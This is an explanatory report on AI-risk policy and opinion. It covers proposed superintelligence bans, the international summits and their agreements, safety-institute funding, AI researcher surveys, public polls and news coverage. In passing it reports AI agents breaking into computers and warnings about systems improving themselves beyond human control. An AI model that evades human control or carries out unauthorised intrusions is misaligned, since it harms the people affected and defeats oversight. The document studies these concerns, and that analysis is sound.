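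By September 2026, lawmakers in both the United States and Britain had also proposed bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until safety standards exist and create a cabinet-level agency, according to Resistbot's petition supporting it, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it and to seek an international agreement. The government declined to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

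Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted that bill and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The letter drew just over half as many names as the statement. Some of the difference may be because ControlAI had gathered support for the statement over many months, but a request for binding regulation is also easier to agree to than a ban.

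### From the Senate hearing to Seoul

Sam Altman, one of the 131 congressional witnesses of 2023, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman first answered the question about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

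Altman asked the senators for an agency to license the most capable models, which Congress has not created. The hearing made AI much more visible, but a warning about extinction entered the official record as a question about employment.

Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, mainly to discuss frontier AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, countries including the United States and China acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models or fund research on their risks.

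In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. As written, this was the strictest commitment any summit produced, but no government could enforce it. Anthropic, one of the 16, dropped its own unilateral commitments to pause less than two years later.

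| Agreement | Who joined | Who stayed out | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No major AI power | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Most Chinese AI companies | Set risk limits and stop if models exceed them |
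| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | US, UK | Inclusive and ethical AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | No major AI power | Voluntary initiatives, mostly on spreading AI's benefits |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | US, China, UK, Google, Meta | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about incidents |

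None of these agreements is legally binding. The rules that bind frontier AI companies come from ordinary legislation, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, neither of which prevents a company from building a more powerful model. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to meet transparency duties. Providers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. SB 53's penalties are much smaller.

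### The reversals of 2025

The Paris summit of February 2025 had "Action" in its title, whereas the Bletchley summit had "Safety". Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and had revoked Joe Biden's executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. His vice president, J.D. Vance, told the delegates, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that heavy regulation could kill a growing industry and said the United States intended to stay ahead.

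The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit statement. Vance objected to regulation, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might well have agreed with the British complaint, since the statement included little about the dangers that delegates had focused on at Bletchley.

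Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the new name better described what the staff had always done. He said their work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias". The government announced a criminal misuse team at the same time, and its press release described closer ties with the national security community.

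Kyle's wording suggests a political motive. "Safety" had come to cover two largely unrelated subjects, catastrophic accidents and offensive chatbot output, and many American conservatives regarded work on offensive output as censorship. A minister who wanted to keep testing whether models could help people build bombs, and to avoid a quarrel with the US government, had good reason to choose another word. The word's double meaning also makes safety papers hard to count.

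In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, an acronym it shares with the Canadian AI Safety Institute). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the job of testing models for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

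The other motive was competition. Both governments wanted AI companies to invest at home, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones. A government will be reluctant to slow its own companies down if it thinks a rival is about to catch up.

The tone changed more than the research did. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. Alignment has less to do with criminals and foreign agents than most work called AI security. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's announcement.

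Obligations on companies changed more. Biden's reporting rules were gone, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress was less hostile to those laws. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill.

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026, this time named for AI's "Impact", focused mostly on development and access. All the major powers joined its declaration, which was easier to accept because it required little of them.

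### Autumn 2026

Officials began talking about the gravest risks again in 2026, after AI agents had started breaking into other people's computers. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

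Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but neither government put that in writing. Two months earlier, Trump had called the case for pacing AI a "sick conspiracy", so the talk of guardrails was a change in what he was willing to say, though nobody can yet check whether anything else changed.

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it along with France, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, six smaller companies and four civil society groups also signed. The text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), begins with a shared interest in AI that is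 "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies that signed promised mechanisms for shutting their systems down. But the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak. Google, one of the companies with the most capable models, did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, where most frontier models come from, and the governments that signed have little direct power over laboratories in either country.

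Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can convene governments but has no power to bind them to a framework. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will be out of office for nearly all of the one-year period.

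British Prime Minister Burnham went further than most heads of government on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned of AI systems that "could build themselves without human control" and called this a dangerous tipping point. He announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under the proposed compact, people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers managed the risks.

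The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to Burnham the day before, and he read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. It also warned that present safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

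It is hard to say what persuaded Burnham. ControlAI lists the prime minister's office among those it has briefed, and the letter from 70 lawmakers had asked him to use the G20 presidency in this way. But he had also heard from his own institute, talked to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend, and seen a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had made possible. Any of these might have been enough. His government had turned down Sobel's ban in September, so it accepts the danger that worries ControlAI but not the remedy.

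### Pledges and annual budgets

Britain was the first country to put large sums into a government body for frontier AI safety. In April 2023 it committed £100 million to a taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The table lists this with the main public commitments elsewhere. The third column matters most, because a five-year pledge and a one-year budget cannot be added or compared directly.

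| Body or programme | Amount | Period | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, later the institute | £100 million | From 2023 | Starting pledge, more than one year |
| UK institute | £66 million | Per year, as of 2025 | Annual funding |
| UK institute | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | Additional pledge, no yearly split |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Grants, partly with company money |
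| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Whole programme | Multi-year total |
| US institute | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Annual appropriation |
| US National Science Foundation | $10.9 million | 2023 | Grants awarded, partly with philanthropic money |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Multi-year pledge |
| CIFAR programme in Canada | C$27 million | Several years | Award from the government through the Canadian institute |
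| CIFAR programme in Canada | C$2.4 million | 2025 | Research funding awarded |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million | From 2024 | Starting budget |

The first two rows do not show that Britain cut its institute's money by a third, because the £100 million was for more than one year. The October 2026 pledge could lead readers to overestimate an increase, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives £120 million as additional investment without a timetable. That money would add £40 million a year to the £66 million if spent over three years, or nearly triple the budget if spent in one.

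Canada is the clearest example of the gap between a pledge and a year's activity. The government gave C$27 million to CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists across the country, to run the research side of its safety institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million, or 9% of that sum, to 12 projects in 2025. Grant programmes normally start slowly because they have to find researchers and review their proposals before paying anyone, but this makes the announced sum a poor guide to how much extra research took place that year.

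The US institute's $10 million budget is very small for the country with most of the leading AI companies. Stanford HAI estimates that the federal government put about $20.4 billion into AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. The institute's budget is about 0.6% of that average, though it doesn't include the access companies give the institute to their models or the expertise other agencies lend it.

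The Alignment Project's funding grew quickly, from £15 million at launch to £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in 8 countries. The grants average £450,000, and a single project can receive up to £1 million. The first round is worth about twenty times what MIRI and FHI together spent on AI safety in 2014, though its recipients will spend the money over a longer period.

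OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that £27 million, or about a fifth, so not all of it is public money. Canada's safety institute and several philanthropic and corporate funders also belong to the coalition behind the project. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe machine-learning systems also drew partly on money from Coefficient Giving. Adding government totals to philanthropic and company totals would therefore count some grants twice.

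### Which risks the money is for

Only some of the work that an institute's budget pays for concerns loss of control. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, advises ministers and does its own research, and it puts its outside grants at more than £15 million. One of its earlier programmes, announced at the Seoul summit, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect systems such as financial markets and healthcare from disruption by AI. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the aim as making society more resilient, which is worth doing but would not help much against a system that its makers could not control.

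The EU AI Office has an even wider remit. It enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, but it also promotes European AI and supports its use in industry. Only one of its units is devoted to safety, so counting its whole €46.5 million as safety spending would be an overstatement. However, its powers to demand information from companies and recommend fines may change their behaviour more than a research grant as large as its budget would.

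ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, has also moved towards security. Its Safeguarded AI programme pays mathematicians and computer scientists to develop ways to prove that an AI system will keep to a specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* now describes the goal as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer and physical systems, and the open call for proposals is on cybersecurity. The new goal is easier to explain to a minister dealing with a cyberattack, but it still addresses catastrophic risk, because software that nobody can break into would also be useful against a rogue AI agent.

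The Treasury's October package allocates £120 million to the institute, £165 million to biosecurity and £130 million to two cyber defence schemes. The institute receives 29% of this £415 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models. A month later, the Prime Minister's Office gave a broader total of £500 million, which covers frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

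The biosecurity money goes towards one of AI's gravest risks, since an engineered pandemic could kill a very large number of people. Most of the package, though, protects Britain from people who misuse AI. Governments have long experience of defending against criminals and hostile states, so officials know what to buy. There is far less to buy against the danger Burnham described in November, of systems that improve themselves beyond human control, because, according to the institute, nobody has a method that reliably works.

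Canada's programme formally includes the loss of human control, along with bias, disinformation and inaccurate answers. Davidson highlights three 2025 projects: a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, safeguards for users of companion chatbots, and a comparison of the reliability of 11 leading models. Much of that work would not count as AI safety under the narrow definition.

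## Surveys of AI researchers and of the public

Pollsters have asked the public many questions about AI since ChatGPT came out, but most can't show whether opinion has changed, because each pollster words them differently. The few that pollsters have repeated word for word deserve the most weight. Among AI researchers, support for more safety research rose sharply before ChatGPT. Public concern jumped around the time ChatGPT arrived, and by mid-2026 it was at roughly its 2023 level on the main repeated questions.

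### Three waves of one survey

AI Impacts, a research group that also produced some of the early funding estimates, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It sent the 2016 survey to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The 2022 survey covered two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third and largest survey, which collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

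| Wave | Responses | Response rate | Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% |

For the last column, respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists the 2022 median alongside other experts' estimates of the danger.

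The share of AI researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, then by one point the next year. AI Impacts carried out the 2022 survey before ChatGPT came out that November, so researchers' opinion had shifted before most of the public had heard of the subject. The field grew quickly in those years, so some of the shift may have come from newcomers rather than from people changing their minds.

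Respondents judged how much priority safety research should have relative to what it had at the time. Far more safety research was going on in 2022 than in 2016, so even the same answer in both years would have meant that researchers wanted more of it in absolute terms. But the survey defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, so a respondent could answer "more" out of concern about bias or reliability without worrying about extinction.

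The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, although they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the first wave, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. Someone can expect a technology earlier without thinking it more dangerous. Estimates can also rise without changing the median, which would still be 5% if everyone who answered above 5% had doubled their estimate between 2022 and 2023.

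Many researchers who are optimistic about AI still see a risk of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### Non-response and wording

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but about 85% of the researchers invited did not take part. The share among everyone invited would be 10.5% if none of the nonrespondents wanted this and 95.5% if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible. If researchers who wanted a higher priority were twice as likely to respond as those who didn't, the share would be about 54%, a much smaller majority.

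The same assumption barely changes the trend. It would lower the 2016 figure from 49% to about 32.5%, but the rise from 2016 to 2023 would still be about 21 points. A bias that stays the same between surveys distorts each level but mostly cancels out of the change, which is the main reason to prefer repeated questions. It would not cancel if the kind of people who responded had changed, and the response rate did fall from 21% to 15%.

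AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Adding four more conferences and journals in 2023 also made no notable difference to the opinions reported. These checks suggest little bias in traits that can be looked up, such as where a person has published, but they can't show whether the people who never replied hold different opinions.

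*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If people who have never thought about the subject are also less likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it, the AI Impacts results will overstate concern. Critics sometimes cite unworried experts as evidence that the danger is imaginary, but some of those experts may not know the arguments. The finding is only a correlation, however, and may also arise because people who find the arguments silly presumably stop reading them.

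Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. The organisers of a public event on existential risk at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers, about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% before the event began, compared with 5% among the researchers. The two groups differed in other ways, and two years of rapid progress separated the surveys, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public.

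The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as who answers it. Grace and colleagues expected this, so they randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions. With random assignment, a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

One version of the survey question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because every catastrophe caused by loss of control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI. Naming a cause probably makes the event easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely. Across the versions, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10%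 chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so a journalist could truthfully report the share as either "over a third" or "more than half".

Answers about timing varied even more with the wording of the question. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answers came to 17 years from the survey. Others gave the probability that this would happen by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 for outperforming people at every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

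The widely cited 5% estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI is rough. It is good evidence that typical AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility, but it does little to show whether 3% or 10% is the better estimate.

The 2023 results are also getting old. As of January 2026, AI Impacts had posted a reanalysis and answers to questions about its methods, but no fourth wave of the survey. The closest current substitute is LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions every month. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, was 70%.

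Those percentages are not an update of the 5%, because fifty deaths is a far less severe outcome than the one the 5% refers to. The panel was also selected, whereas AI Impacts invited every author it could find in its target population. But the Forecasting Research Institute does repeat questions, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), so its panel could eventually provide the trend data that AI Impacts' survey no longer provides.

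### The public since 2015

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports found that 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, while 20% expected more good than harm. Few pollsters asked specifically about fears for human survival before 2023.

In 2015, Monmouth University in New Jersey asked Americans whether they worried that intelligent machines might someday endanger humanity's survival, and 44% were at least somewhat worried. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question, 55% were. Answers about AI's effect on daily life barely changed over those eight years, so the rise did not just reflect a more negative view of technology in general. Two polls eight years apart can't show when opinion changed, although Monmouth published the second within three months of ChatGPT's release.

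Americans' concern about AI rose most sharply between 2022 and 2023. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports yearly figures for the share of US adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, including in June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 people. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. In Britain, after six years of asking, YouGov (2023) found a sudden 10-point rise in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival.

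YouGov has also asked Americans several times how concerned they are by the prospect that AI "will cause the end of the human race".

| When | Very or somewhat concerned | People questioned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

YouGov (2023) first asked the question less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, and repeated it that November. The figure fell from 46% in the first poll to 36% in late 2024, a low reported by the trade publication MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025), rose to 43% over the next three months, and was 45% by spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The smaller polls have a margin of error of about four points, so the one-point difference between the first and last figures is within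 that margin, but the ten-point fall and nine-point rise are too large to put down to chance.

Fear may have faded in 2024 because people had started using chatbots without coming to harm. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. But familiarity doesn't always reduce fear. In the 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents.

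Answers to an identically worded question may also depend on the questions before it. This one was the third of three in April 2023. In the results published for spring 2026 it was the thirtieth, after others about deepfakes, harmful weapons and lost jobs, which might have put people in a gloomier mood. In April 2023 or shortly before, YouGov also tried a variant that asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and reported that 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so concern about technology in general ought to be at least as high as concern about AI, but it was lower. The gap is small enough to be sampling error, but more specific wording also produced more worry among researchers, whose estimate was higher when the question mentioned loss of control.

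Other repeated poll questions also show public opinion of AI worsening again in 2025 and 2026. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that attitudes had worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, as Semafor reported, and among people under 30 the share was close to half. Concern about jobs explains part of this change. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

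### The polls of autumn 2026

Polls about human survival produced much higher numbers in September 2026, when Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams had published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

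The 28-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% doesn't show that concern has risen since the spring, because the questions differed. YouGov asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* survival, which is much easier to agree with. The 73% isn't comparable with Quinnipiac's own 2023 result either. In that poll, covered in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, people chose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it, and 54% chose the threat. Someone who expected AI to do a lot of good but thought it might also be dangerous had to pick one answer in 2023, but could say "somewhat concerned" in 2026.

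The word "concern" is ambiguous because it mixes how likely people think an event is with how bad it would be. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters, ending in early June 2026, in which 27% said it was *likely* that AI would cause human extinction. Someone who put the risk at 5%, like the median AI researcher, might well be concerned about it but would not call it likely. So 27%, 45% and 73% could all describe the same public at the same time.

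YouGov's repeated question provides better evidence of a real rise. In 2023 roughly equal shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the shares were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The national total must have risen unless moderates became much less concerned. Of the two groups, however, only liberals became more concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar division later that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The parties are starting to disagree on a subject they agreed on in 2023, which could make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both.

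Answers to questions about the speed of AI development changed less. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, using a different version of the question.

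The 63% and 64% figures are close partly because the two polls were designed differently. Pew recorded 16% of people as "not sure", while AP-NORC recorded almost none. Among people who gave an opinion, about 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's poll and about 66% in AP-NORC's. This difference isn't reliable evidence of a fall either. But the polls do show that a clear majority wanted slower development well before Amodei, Altman and Musk said so in public.

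More people want to slow AI development than to halt it. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose halting the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% also supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders.

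But the public worries more about people misusing AI than about the loss of control that first motivated AI safety research. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Governments have similar priorities when they fund security against criminals and hostile states.

Americans were more negative than positive about AI in five surveys that worded the question differently, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In one of them, from Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's present impact on society negative and 10% called it positive, while most thought it mixed. The agreement between surveys makes the overall finding more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether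 opinion has changed. Our World in Data (2026) notes that few sources allow anyone to study trends over time.

Americans' views of AI are also not typical of the world. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research, warns against generalising from the places pollsters study most. Where people are excited about AI, many may still fear a catastrophe, but their government will feel less pressure to slow AI down.

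### Concern without salience

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with their other concerns, and in politics it usually means whether the issue affects their vote. People can agree that a risk is grave when a pollster asks about it, yet not think about it otherwise.

In the poll that Jain presented, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Most of the 6% therefore cared about AI for some other reason, such as jobs. These small shares are approximate because of rounding, but rounding could not explain the gap between the two groups.

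Part of the gap comes from the form of the questions. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. But they rated each priority separately, and eight in ten said the same about protecting American workers. When respondents can give only two answers, they have to weigh AI against the cost of living. Comparison also matters in YouGov's 2023 results, where almost half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

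People who fear AI can reasonably vote on other issues. A voter who thinks AI will kill everyone in forty years still has to pay this month's rent, and may see no candidate who would make a difference. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. People who trust neither party have little reason to base their vote on AI, even if they are very afraid of it.

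People who follow AI closely tend to overestimate how quickly the rest of the public will start paying attention to it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters surveyed about 2025 were roughly right about AI systems' test scores and underestimated companies' revenue growth, but they overestimated how salient AI would become to the public. Jain's figures predate the summer's security incidents and the September warnings, so AI's salience may have risen since, but the autumn polls mostly measured concern, which was already high.

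## News coverage, search data and what caused the jumps in attention

News coverage and web searches come closer than polls to measuring how much attention AI gets, because an editor who runs a story about AI has to leave out another, and people mostly search for what is already on their minds. Coverage of AI rose about sixfold in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only a small part of that coverage was about human extinction, and it is harder to establish what caused those stories.

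### Counts of news stories

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023), Nerlich searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, an average of only about 110 a year worldwide. The yearly number began to climb around 2017, probably because of advances in machine learning and growing ethical concerns.

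A narrower search of British newspapers produced about 200 articles, the first from 2007. For years they repeatedly featured the same few people, including Bostrom, Musk and the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded CSER. Nerlich describes the subject as exploding in 2023, when Hinton and Altman also began to appear. The search would have missed an article that warned of "extinction" without using the phrase "existential risk", and would have included one about pandemics that mentioned AI in passing.

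Researchers writing in The Conversation compared AI with older fears by collecting every New York Times, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post article from 1980 to 2023 that contained "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After they removed articles about religion and entertainment, 9,380 mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. The Independent reported that AI overtook nuclear war for the first time in 2023. A general rise in gloomy journalism would not explain that, since it should have affected all four subjects. However, the count does not distinguish articles that predict an AI apocalypse from those that mock the idea.

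Most of the growth in news stories about AI's dangers after ChatGPT's release came from growth in AI coverage overall. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) used Google to search 18 of the most visited English-language news sites for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning", and analysed 5,846 articles from the six months on either side of the release. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842, a 6.4-fold increase, although their abstract calls it tenfold. The share of articles with language about danger, such as warnings, weapons or crime, rose only from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures imply that such articles rose from about 50 to about 377 a month, and that roughly four-fifths of the increase would have happened even if their share had stayed the same.

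The tone did change, however. Two annotators each read 200 sentences about danger published before the release and 200 published after it. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also rose, from around 15% to around 29%. That group would presumably include mentions of extinction, but also any vague reference to "the dangers of AI".

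Google may favour recent articles, which would exaggerate the rise. The later period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the CAIS statement. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from ChatGPT's.

Extinction was a minority subject elsewhere too. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), articles about short-term risks in Swedish opinion pages increased more after ChatGPT than articles about long-term ones, and most AI articles made no argument about risk. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of a large Reddit forum, societal collapse and existential threats featured in 1.9% of early posts and a slightly smaller share later, while privacy concerns rose from 0.8% to 2.6%.

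### What search data can show

Google Trends scores a search term's popularity from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest point on the chart for the chosen place and period. *Super forecasting the technological singularity risks from artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare terms on one chart. In February 2021 AI scored 61, cybersecurity 73 and cyber risk 3, so people searched for AI about twenty times as often as for cyber risk.

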